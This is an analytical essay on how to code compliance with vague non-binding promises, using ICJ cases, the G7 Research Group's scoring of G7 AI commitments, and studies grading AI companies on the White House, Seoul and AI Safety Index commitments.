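Of the three verbs, "work towards" has the most demanding definition in the manual. It means applying diplomacy, "such as drafting proposals, putting forth new ideas, encouraging new initiatives". Making no effort, resisting or destroying others' efforts, and "merely tagging along with the consensus reached" do not count. By contrast, the manual treats "encourage" as a soft commitment that requires no concrete action.

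To satisfy "work towards", a signatory must therefore take at least one step of its own that would bring the goal closer if others responded. One proposal may be enough for a promise that lasts a year. For an open-ended promise, a coder would want to see further steps, or an explanation of why the work stopped.

The definition is about diplomacy, so it needs adapting for promises about domestic or company conduct. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing". A developer could take a step of its own by drafting a format for incident reports, running a pilot exchange with two competitors, or assigning staff to answer queries from safety institutes. Publishing a statement that sharing is important would not be enough.

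Governments can fail to comply with a promise to "work towards" something. In a 2011 climate commitment, the G20 leaders wrote that they "stand ready to work towards" a goal, and their compliance averaged 28%. It is unclear how far the coders relied on the dictionary, and "stand ready", which has no definition, makes the promise even weaker.

The rule against tagging along may be too strict for a declaration with ninety signatories. Ninety separate proposals for the same register or standard would be unmanageable, and some governments have only two or three officials who work on AI. Due diligence allows for differences in capability, so it seems fair to accept detailed comments on another country's draft, or a trial of it at home, as contributions. Signing the final text along with everyone else would still not count.

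Useful records include drafts, proposals submitted to a meeting, amendments, budgets and reports on pilots. Most should carry the signatory's name, because a joint communiqué rarely shows who did the work.

### A short table of tests, and "as appropriate"

| Wording | Least conduct that satisfies it | Conduct that breaches it | Records to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | Contributes something partners can use, and tells them of relevant plans before deciding | Refuses reasonable requests without explanation, abandons the agreed channel, or informs partners only after deciding | Joint papers with named contributors, data agreements, dated notices and replies |
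| "Consider" | Examines the specific proposal before deciding, and has reasons for the decision | Decides without examining the proposal, or examines it only afterwards | Options papers, consultations, minutes, decisions with reasons |
| "Work towards" | Takes a step of its own that would bring the goal closer | Does nothing, obstructs others, or only joins the final consensus | Drafts, proposals, amendments, budgets, pilots |
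| "As appropriate", added to any of these | Acts where its own stated criteria apply, and explains the exceptions | Never acts and never explains why | Published criteria, reasons in individual cases |

"As appropriate" appears in the Hiroshima action on information sharing, and a signatory could cite it to excuse almost anything. The manual does not define the phrase. Its closest entry defines "as needed" as "according to need".

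The whaling case is more helpful. The treaty let a government attach whatever conditions it "thinks fit" to a research permit, and Japan argued that this gave it discretion to decide what counted as research whaling. The ICJ accepted that a government could refuse a permit or choose its conditions. But it held that whether the whaling was for purposes of scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", and it looked to Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision.

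A coder can read "as appropriate" in a similar way. The signatory may choose the means and the occasion, but it should be able to explain the choice. Almost anyone would agree that it is appropriate for a developer to withhold the details of a security flaw until it has fixed the flaw. But if the developer shared nothing for two years and published no criteria, the coder would have no reason to think that it had exercised any judgment. The phrase is harder to test when it follows "consider", because a government that promises to consider a measure as appropriate can reply that considering it was never appropriate. A coder should probably list such a sentence as untestable.

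Missing evidence is a harder problem for a coder than for a judge. The ICJ could question Japan and draw conclusions from a poor answer. A coder usually has only public documents, and governments often keep options papers private. The Global Governance Program gives the lowest grade when a full search finds nothing. This gives governments a reason to publish, but a government that acted privately gets the same grade as one that did nothing. For "consider", it seems better to ask the government directly, and then to record "not shown" separately from "breached".

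### Three hard cases

Suppose again that ministers have promised to consider creating a shared register of AI incidents. One government commissions a study, consults developers and hospitals, and then announces that it will not take part, because its existing reporting scheme collects the same information at lower cost. It has kept its promise. Neither the ICJ majority nor Charlesworth would have required it to join. But if it had made the decision in March and received the study in May, it would have broken the promise, however good the study was.

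If the ministers had promised to "work towards" the register, the same refusal would normally be a breach, because the government would have stopped working towards the goal. The government might still earn partial credit for steps it took before refusing, and it could avoid the breach by proposing another route to the same end, such as linking the national schemes. According to the manual, non-compliance may be wise if conditions have changed dramatically or new knowledge has become available, so the coder should record the government's reasons next to the grade without changing the grade.

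The second government attends every meeting about the register and proposes nothing. This is close to the manual's description of tagging along, so it fails "work towards". It probably fails "cooperate" as well, unless it answered questionnaires, supplied data or commented on drafts between meetings. Its attendance is not evidence for or against "consider", because the analysis would have happened in its own ministries. Many of these meetings are closed, so an official who never submitted a paper may still have argued persuasively in the room. Before failing the government, a coder should look for a chair's summary or ask another participant, but should not pass it on attendance alone.

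The third government runs joint safety tests with a partner's institute and shares the results promptly, but meanwhile repeals its own rule that developers must report serious incidents. Whether it is complying with a declaration on AI safety depends on what it promised to cooperate on. If it promised to cooperate on testing, it kept that promise. The repeal is a separate matter, though many people would feel that it rules out compliance. The ICJ likewise judged Uruguay's duty to cooperate separately from its duty to protect the river, and found that Uruguay had breached the first but not the second.

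If the promise was to cooperate on incident reporting, the repeal concerns the subject of that cooperation, so the government needed to tell its partners beforehand, as Uruguay needed to inform the commission before licensing the mills. If the promise was to work towards common reporting rules, the repeal works against that goal, and the manual's lowest grade covers "actions counter to compliance". A coder who grades only the promise to cooperate on testing should still mention the repeal, because a reader who sees full marks may otherwise assume that the country's safety policy has become stronger.

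### Putting words into a vague text

A diplomat might object that all these tests are invented. The drafters chose "consider" because they could not agree on "adopt", so a coder who requires an options paper is grading governments on a promise they chose not to make.

In the whaling case, Australia proposed four criteria for scientific research, including peer review and achievable objectives. The ICJ rejected them as a definition because they mostly reflected one expert's view of well-conceived research, not the meaning of the words in the treaty. A coder who requires a public consultation before accepting that a government "considered" something makes the same mistake, because consultation is good practice but not part of what the word means.

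The objection does not show that the words are meaningless. In the Pulp Mills case, the judges read the river treaty "in good faith in accordance with the ordinary meaning" of its terms, in their context and in light of its purpose. The signatories of a declaration also chose ordinary words and published them for others to read. They could have written "take note of" instead, or nothing. Most English speakers would agree that a government that decides on a proposal without examining it has not considered it.

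The manual's advice is to interpret words as the leaders intended, but this works poorly when leaders chose a vague word because they intended different things. A safer approach is to look for the least that every signatory could have understood by the word, so the table sets minimums. For the same reason, the options paper in the table is an example of evidence, not a requirement. Minutes of a discussion or a letter giving reasons could show the same thing.

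The coder still has some discretion, particularly over how early notice must come and how large a contribution must be. The coder can publish the tests before collecting evidence, invite the signatories to dispute them, and report how many grades would change under a looser reading. A government that thinks a test is too strict would then have to explain what it meant by the verb, which most declarations don't do.

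## Turning evidence into a score: G7 promises on AI

Even with a test for "cooperate" or "work towards", a coder has to turn press releases and meeting notes into a grade. The Toronto group uses a three-point scale, and G7 members score highly on the AI promises it has assessed. A 2024 promise about AI and equal opportunities at work is a good case to examine because the group published both its scoring rule and the evidence for each member.

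### Three grades and a percentage

Under the Global Governance Program's manual, a member earns +1 for full or nearly full compliance with a commitment and −1 for complete or nearly complete failure. A member gets 0 for a "work in progress", an initiative that its government launched but did not finish before the next summit, or for an "inability to commit", where something outside the executive branch, such as a hostile parliament, prevented the government from acting. The program then averages the grades of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU).

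Few readers are used to a scale from −1 to +1, so the group also publishes percentages, using this formula:

percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A score of +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%. An average of +0.75 becomes (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 87.5%, which the group rounds to 88%.

The percentages are based on the average of members' scores, not on how much of the promised work governments completed. A score of 88% can mean that six of the eight members complied fully and two partly. If all eight launched a programme and none finished it, the group would score 50%. The same average can also come from very different records. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar 2025) gives 50% for a promise on climate adaptation, on which Britain scored +1, the United States −1 and the other six members 0.

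Each member makes up an eighth of the average, so grading one government one step higher or lower changes the result by about six percentage points, enough to move it from 88% to 94%. The scale also treats the step from failure to partial compliance as equal to the step from partial to full compliance, though starting a programme is usually much easier than finishing one.

### Too little evidence and too much

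If a full search finds no evidence of action, the member gets −1, and the coder lists the sources searched instead of giving the usual description of the country's actions. A government that acted against its promise also gets −1, so readers can distinguish the two cases only by reading the full report.

The manual has a different rule for governments with long records. If a coder finds, say, 36 relevant actions by the United States, the coder need only report about eight that qualify it for full compliance and add a footnote saying there are more. For the two lower grades, coders must also report any actions against the commitment. The instructions for full compliance don't mention such actions, so a coder who followed them literally could stop once a government had qualified, without reporting anything it did against the commitment.

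### The promise about AI at work

At their June 2024 summit in Apulia, in southern Italy, G7 leaders promised to "work to ensure" that AI would have several good effects on working life. The group divided the sentence into four commitments and scored one of them, that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) set out the rule in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report*, which covers the period to 20 December 2024. They use the manual's definition of "ensure", which refers to a result, and define "equal opportunities" as access to employment regardless of gender, race, age, immigrant status and similar characteristics. The scoring rule, however, counts actions:

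| Grade | What the member did |
|---|---|
| +1 | At least four strong actions |
| 0 | One to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones |
| −1 | No strong actions and fewer than four weak ones; or actions that contradict the commitment; or steps to bring AI into the workplace but none to foster inclusiveness |

Strong actions include setting up retraining programmes, funding research on how AI will change work, creating AI jobs, teaching AI skills in marginalised communities and leading international summits on AI and work. Weak actions include attending meetings, consulting labour organisations and expressing support for the goal. Under this rule, a government could score 50% by sending officials to four meetings.

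At the interim stage, six members scored +1, while France and Italy scored 0. The average was +0.75 (6 ÷ 8), or 88%. In the final report, which covers the period to 15 May 2025, Italy's score rose to +1, which raised the average to +0.88, or 94%.

### France and Italy

The interim report has nine entries for France. The economy ministry announced an AI training module for its staff. A recovery fund gave €400,000 to a company's AI workshop in Toulon, which was expected to create about 30 jobs. Before the Paris AI summit, the government opened two calls for projects, one of which included the future of work as a theme. The other entries are mostly meetings and statements. The coder concluded that France had taken only "a few strong actions" and gave it a score of 0.

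By May 2025 France had hosted the Paris summit, which included side events on the future of work. A national research institute had agreed with the University of Lorraine to develop digital strategies and skills, and French diplomats were promoting Current AI, a partnership that aims to raise €2.5 billion for AI capacity worldwide. Several of these resemble the rule's examples of strong actions, such as leading summits and working with universities. But Rudolph and MacKellar record in the final report that France stayed at 0, partly because it had not allocated significant money or reformed its laws. The rule requires neither a minimum sum nor legal reform.

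Italy had 19 entries at the interim stage. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni discussed AI with the president of Singapore, the president of Microsoft and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. Ministers gave speeches. The government worked with the UN Development Programme on an AI hub for Africa and began piloting the monitoring system for the Hiroshima code. The coder found that Italy "has not engaged in strong actions" and gave it a score of 0.

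The final report adds five entries for Italy:

- Meloni chaired a G7 leaders' meeting that discussed AI, after which the G7 was to identify organisations that follow the Hiroshima principles.
- Italy joined the Paris summit statement.
- It launched the monitoring system for the Hiroshima code at the OECD.
- A junior minister reaffirmed support for the African hub.
- Meloni met the president of the United Arab Emirates, which announced $40 billion of investment in Italy.

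The coder now found that Italy had taken strong actions, and raised it to +1.

It is hard to see how Italy reached the threshold. Going from no strong actions to four would require at least four of the five new entries to be strong, unless the coder reclassified some older ones. But a verbal reaffirmation counts as weak under the rule, and signing a summit statement is not much stronger. None of the five is mainly about workers. The coders didn't mark which entries they considered strong, so readers cannot reconstruct the count.

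Italy would probably have stayed at 0 under the standard that the coder applied to France, because its entries include no significant sum of Italian public money and no legal reform. The final result would then have stayed at 88%. Different volunteers graded the two countries, which may explain why the standards differed.

### What four actions can show

Some of the evidence for other members fits the promise well. The US government announced more than $100 million to support education and careers for marginalised groups and to develop ethical AI. Britain opened a £6.4 million fund to help small firms in professional and business services train their employees in AI.

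Other entries have little to do with the commitment. Japan's include a government video about using AI in the fishing industry to check the quality of tuna, and a ¥500 billion project on driver-assistance technology by Toyota and the telecommunications company NTT. The coder credited the project to the government because the state owns about a third of NTT. Apart from two joint G7 statements, no entry in Japan's interim record mentions a disadvantaged group of workers. A strict coder might have given Japan −1 under the clause for governments that promote AI at work without fostering inclusiveness, but Japan received +1.

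Even the most relevant actions show only effort. AI fosters equal opportunities if it changes who gets jobs, training or promotion. A coder could check this with data such as the share of women in AI training or the employment gap between cities and rural areas, but the rule doesn't require it. A training fund counts as a strong action even if all the money goes to people who already have secure, well-paid jobs. Nearly everything in the members' records is an output, such as a fund, a report or a new body, and the coders cite almost nothing about the outcome for workers.

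A reasonable defence of the rule is that the leaders promised only to "work to ensure" the result, and that effects on the labour market would rarely be visible within eleven months. On this view, a coder should ask whether governments tried, and counting their actions is a fair way to find out. The score would then support the modest claim that most G7 governments took several steps on AI, skills and jobs, but not the claim that AI made opportunities at work more equal in those countries.

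In September 2024, the G7's labour ministers agreed on the action plan on AI at work that the leaders had promised in Apulia (G7, 2024). They asked the OECD and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, to report on progress. Those reports could help a coder a good deal if they cover what happens in workplaces, but much less if they only list policies.

### Whether large governments pass more easily

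The threshold of four strong actions is the same for every member. A government with more ministries, agencies and money makes more announcements, so in principle it should reach the threshold sooner. The interim report has 26 entries for the United States, compared with nine for France and eight for Germany.

Elsewhere, the manual tells coders to hold members responsible according to their relative capability, and suggests comparing government revenues. In its example for 2007, US revenue was about four and a half times Canada's. The rule for the AI promise doesn't adjust for capability. The manual separately multiplies each member's compliance score by its economic output to indicate a summit's potential impact. For the promise on AI at work, this would account for the size of the economy in which the actions took place, but would not measure whether any worker had a fairer chance.

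The way coders divide up announcements can also help a large administration. On 4 July 2024, the European Commission announced a €108 million investment in digital skills and technology. The EU's record has one entry for this total and four more for investments of €55 million, €25 million, €20 million and €8 million, which add up to €108 million. All five entries cite the same press release. Four of Canada's entries concern one regional AI funding programme, which ministers announced nationally and then in the Prairies, southern Ontario and British Columbia. If coders counted each entry as a strong action, a single press release or programme would be enough for full compliance. Both members had other evidence and might well have passed anyway, but coders should have a rule for whether a programme counts once or every time a minister mentions it.

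Size does not predict the grades very well. Germany passed at the interim stage with eight entries, while Italy had 19 and did not pass. Nancy Scott, the legal adviser to the G7 Research Group, gives members' averages for the 22 digital promises the group has assessed. Britain leads with 90%, followed by the EU with 88% and Canada with 86%. The United States, France and Germany have 76% each, Japan has 71% and Italy 51%. Canada scores higher than the United States and Japan, which have much larger economies.

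Language may also affect the scores. The coders relied on Google Translate for many of the French, German and Japanese sources, and a government loses marks if they fail to find its records. This could partly explain why Britain and Canada score well and Japan does not, but it cannot explain the American score. The averages alone are not enough to test the idea.

### The record on AI since 2018

The average of 92% that Kirton reports for AI covers four promises made between 2018 and 2023. The average for all subjects over the whole history of the summits is 78%. Adding the Apulia promise and two from the 2025 Kananaskis summit that mention AI makes seven:

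| Summit | What the leaders promised | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote workforce development and retraining for new jobs, including for women and underrepresented groups | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | "aim to rally all partners" around an open and human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
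| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investments in AI adoption programmes for small and medium-sized firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure, resilient and affordable energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The seven scores average about 91%, so the later results barely change Kirton's figure. But a score of 100% can reflect very different achievements, as two of the promises show. The Hiroshima promise had a definite product and a deadline, so anyone could check whether the process existed by the end of 2023. At Biarritz, the leaders promised to continue exploring ways to advance their own work, with the aim of sharing research results and best practices. A government could keep that promise by taking part in almost any international discussion of AI, and would probably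 break it only by refusing to take part in any.

The comparison with 78% also makes AI look more exceptional than it is, because compliance with promises on all subjects has been much higher at recent summits than over the group's whole record. According to van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, it averaged 90% for the 2021 summit, 96% for 2023, 92% for 2024 and 80% for 2025. The AI promises in the table from those summits scored 94%, 100%, 94% and 88%. They were therefore two to eight percentage points above the average for the same summit, a smaller lead than the fourteen points in the comparison with 78%.

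Even that advantage depends on very few cases. By Kirton's count, the leaders made 105 commitments on AI between 2018 and 2025. The group has scored nine of them: the seven in the table and two broader promises to close digital divides, made in 2024 and 2025, which scored 94% each. Leaving out the Charlevoix promise, which had the lowest score, raises his average for the first four to 98%.

Compliance with both Kananaskis promises rose during the year. At the end of December 2025, it was 75% for the promise about small firms and 81% for the one about energy. By 1 June 2026, both had reached 88%, with six members scoring +1 and two scoring 0 on each. The 0 scores, for partial compliance, went to Japan and the United States on small firms and to Japan and Britain on energy.

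### Infrastructure and critical minerals

The contrast between vague and specific promises is clearer in two other results from Kananaskis. The leaders wrote that they would "continue to work with" developing countries on "quality infrastructure, such as economic corridors". All eight members scored +1. They also promised to develop a roadmap, including minimum criteria, for markets in critical minerals that meet common standards, and to evaluate the possible effects on markets. This promise scored 31%, the lowest result of the twenty. Five members scored 0, and France, Germany and Japan scored −1.

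G7 governments finance infrastructure abroad every year, so each could easily point to a project that showed it was continuing to work with its partners. The minerals promise named a document and described its contents, which made any shortfall visible. A roadmap may have existed despite the low score. Kirton lists a document on critical minerals markets among those that G7 energy ministers issued in Toronto in October 2025. The group also graded each member separately, although the members would produce a roadmap together.

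The G7 leaders took a greater risk of falling short with the minerals promise than with the infrastructure promise. A government that did a fair amount of work on standards could still score lower than one that kept up its usual infrastructure projects. The percentages alone therefore don't show that the G7 cared about infrastructure and neglected minerals. Two promises on different subjects also can't establish that vaguer wording generally raises scores, since that would require comparing many more.

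### The group's caveats and the case for overall judgment

The Toronto group acknowledges several limits in its work. Its volunteers use only public information, including media reports. The final reports stop a few weeks before the next summit, so they miss anything governments do after that. The group calls each report a "living document", invites corrections and says it can change the scores if new material emerges. It also says the project receives no direct funding and is entirely separate from the group's sponsored conferences.

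These caveats mostly concern missing or mistaken evidence. A correction from the French government might add a programme that the coder overlooked, but it would not settle whether four programmes amount to fostering equality, which depends on the rule and how the coder applies it.

The manual leaves coders considerable room for judgment. It tells them to give more weight to whatever comes first in a commitment and to its more specific elements. A member may earn +1 without fully achieving every element, as long as the coder specifies how much is enough and justifies the choice. There is a good argument for holistic scoring, in which the coder judges a record as a whole. A simple count gives a €400,000 workshop the same weight as a national retraining programme, and a sensible coder can correct for this. The coder who kept France at 0 for its lack of significant funding was arguably making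 that correction.

The group defends an overall judgment most explicitly in the case of the United States. All 26 of the American entries in the interim report date from the Biden administration. In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and in April it replaced a memorandum on how federal agencies should manage the risks of AI. Under the rule, cancelling strong actions or their associated policies may count as contradicting the commitment, which would mean a grade of −1.

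The coders listed both repeals but kept the United States at +1. They argued that the repeals did not reverse policies on inclusive AI or directly undermine equal opportunities at work. They also concluded that the repeals did not outweigh continuing American efforts on education and apprenticeships, including an executive order that Trump signed in April 2025. Over the same period, the average American score for all twenty promises fell from 95% to 75%.

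The argument is plausible for the repeals, since a memorandum on risk management in federal agencies has little to do with equality at work. But the coders were less strict about relevance when they collected evidence in America's favour, which included safety guidance from the Department of Commerce, agreements with two developers to test new models, and a framework for AI in national security. If a government gets credit on inclusiveness for adopting general AI safety measures, it should lose credit for repealing them.

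Grading the United States 0 would have lowered the final result from 94% to 88%, and grading it −1 would have lowered the result to 81%. Coders can still judge a record as a whole, but they should decide beforehand which kinds of measure are relevant to the promise and apply that decision to both new policies and repeals.

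## Scoring AI companies on what they disclose

AI companies have also made non-binding promises, which are often harder to check than those of governments. G7 governments usually pass their budgets and laws in public, but outsiders may learn how a company tests its models and protects them from theft only if the company describes this work. Even so, researchers have graded companies on several sets of promises, using methods that range from yes-or-no criteria to letter grades from a panel of experts.

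### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The document listing the commitments is three pages long and does not specify how much testing, sharing or reporting would be enough.

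In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 criteria, each based on an excerpt from the text. They gave a company 1 on a criterion if they found public documents showing that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 if the documents were insufficient or they found none. They therefore treated missing evidence as failure, much as the Toronto coders do.

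The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers each scored all 480 combinations of company and criterion. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, met the most criteria, with 25 of the 30 (83%). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, met 24 (80%), Google 23 (77%) and Microsoft 22 (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The average was 52%. In a shorter conference version, Wang and colleagues give an average of 54%.

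| Promise | Criteria | Average score | Companies with 100% | Companies with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 | 11 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
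| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |

The average score is 52% if each of the 30 criteria counts equally and 48% if each of the eight promises does. The first figure is higher because public reporting, on which companies did fairly well, has seven of the criteria.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies. Membership helped most of them meet a criterion on sharing information about risks, but that criterion is worth only about three percentage points. The rest of the gap is probably because the members are mostly large developers, with more models to document and more staff to do it.

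### From "work toward" to a number

The promise on information sharing shows how a vague sentence becomes a score. The companies undertook to "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to establish or join a forum for developing safety standards, and noted that such a forum could help its members exchange information on new threats. Wang and colleagues derived four criteria from this:

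- The company shares safety information with other companies beyond what is already public. Seven of the sixteen passed.
- It shares such information with government. Two passed.
- It has established or joined a forum on safety standards. All sixteen passed.
- The forum restricts its membership and exchanges sensitive information on risks. Seven passed.

That makes 32 passes out of a possible 64, which is the 50% in the table.

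To meet the criterion on government, a company must share the information mainly for the sake of safety, through a sustained channel that it helped set up. Testimony to the Senate doesn't count, because senators initiate it and it isn't continuous. Adobe failed because the researchers found no sign that its annual event with government involved anything beyond public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, each because of a memorandum that let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine its models directly.

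All sixteen companies passed the criterion on forums because they belonged to the same consortium, which the institute had organised. The researchers would have reported 100% compliance if they had scored only that criterion, and 12.5% if they had scored only the one on government.

The criterion on government is arguably stricter than the promise. A company that spent 2024 negotiating a memorandum would have been working toward sharing, but would have scored 0 unless it reached an agreement. A signed memorandum, however, shows only that a channel exists, not that anything useful passed through it.

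The same uncertainty applies to information sharing between companies. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it reported that members had shared information under the agreement, but not which members had shared what. A coder could accept this as evidence of sharing, but could not use it to grade any single company.

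### Low marks for security, high marks for watermarks

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, averaging 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for secure storage of the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and a rule limiting access to staff who need it. General statements about cybersecurity did not count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three criteria, Amazon and Google met one, and the other eleven companies met none. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

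This doesn't show that eleven companies left their models unprotected. A company has good reason not to tell thieves how it guards its model weights, and the companies never promised to publish these measures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that complete openness could weaken security, but argue that each criterion was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without much danger. They also point out that the promise made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. Meta is also an awkward case. The promise concerns proprietary and unreleased weights, but they scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights it had already released publicly.

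The highest average, 92%, is inflated for a related reason. The promise on watermarking covers AI-generated audio and images, and many of the sixteen companies didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave these companies full marks because the promise didn't apply to them. Among the companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%. Without the watermarking promise, the average for all criteria falls from 52% to 46%.

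The score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws depends on how one interprets the word "or". The companies promised to establish bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate criterion. Adobe therefore scored 50% for adding AI to its existing programme, although that appears to be all the sentence requires. Under the Toronto rule for "or", eight of the sixteen companies kept the promise, and the average would be 50% instead of 34%.

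### The frameworks promised in Seoul

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies accepted a more definite task, which was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. According to the text that the UK government released, each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it was adequately mitigated
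- explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one
- assign responsibility and resources for all this inside the company
- be open about how it carries out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play.

In the strongest sentence, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot reduce its risks enough. The text also repeats the White House list in shorter form, including the promise to "work toward information sharing".

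Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, announced the results of its *Seoul Commitment Tracker*, which gave each of the original sixteen signatories a letter grade. Anthropic received the highest, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, had failed to fulfil every component of the promise in public.

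The grades combine whether a company published what it had promised with how good the document was. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, which helps to explain why none earned an A even though some had met the deadline. A reader who wants to know only whether a company kept its promise needs the first judgement separately, because the signatories did not promise to meet a watchdog's standards for quality.

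Even the first judgement is difficult because the frameworks contain conditions. Meta's framework offers protection against theft as far as it is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google's framework says its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. The Seoul text contains neither condition. A coder could score such a framework as full compliance because it exists, or as partial compliance because the company reserved the right not to follow it.

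### Twelve frameworks, or six

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve companies had published frameworks as of December 2025. Four companies had by then joined the original sixteen signatories, so twelve out of twenty, or 60%, had published the frameworks they promised, some after the deadline.

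METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six of the remaining eight companies as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Accepting those two documents would raise the count to fourteen, or 70%.

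A stricter coder would check what the frameworks contain. Three of the elements METR records correspond closely to the Seoul text. Nine of the twelve frameworks define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that test, compliance falls to six out of twenty companies, or 30%. Even this test covers only what companies wrote, and a framework can include halting conditions that the company would never apply.

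The count has probably changed little since then among the best-known developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists seven of them as signatories. Five of the seven had published a framework. The other two, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had not, almost sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, had not signed.

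### A late report and a weaker pledge

The companies promised in Seoul to publish a framework and to follow it when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish detailed results of its safety tests until more than a month later. That August, according to *TIME*, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

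The text partly supports both sides. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and a late report doesn't show that Google failed to do so. They also promised "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments, but set no date for it. Google broke its promise if the coding rule requires a report on the day of release, but was merely slow if the rule accepts a report at any time. A good argument for the stricter rule is that people who start using a model in March cannot benefit from safety information that appears in late April. But a coder who adopts it adds a deadline that the companies did not accept.

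A more serious dispute concerns the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's reviewers calling this "moving the goalposts".

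It is unclear whether this also breaks the Seoul commitments. The text allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if they publish their reasons, and the promise to stop is in paragraph IV. A company could therefore argue that it may revise even this promise as long as it explains why. A critic could answer that the clause refers to the evolving state of the science, which doesn't include a competitor's behaviour. The critic seems to have the better argument, but a coder would have to justify the choice. A coder would also have to date the score, because a score from February 2025 may rest on a pledge that the company has since withdrawn.

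### Grades from a panel

The AI Safety Index works very differently from the White House rubric. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with A+ worth 4.3 and F worth 0, and averaged them.

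| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | No |
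| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

A panel can discount a framework that has little effect in practice. METR counts xAI's framework like any other, but the institute complains that no procedure connects xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, and the panel gave xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework at all, scored only one step lower, at D-. The institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation. It also gave the panel a guide to Chinese law so the experts wouldn't assume that a company does nothing just because it publishes little.

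The drawback is that outsiders cannot reconstruct the institute's grades. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, and the experts didn't have to use the same weights. If Mistral disagreed with its F, it could correct the evidence but could not work out how much the correction should change its grade. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released a justification for every 0 and 1, so Adobe could contest a particular mark.

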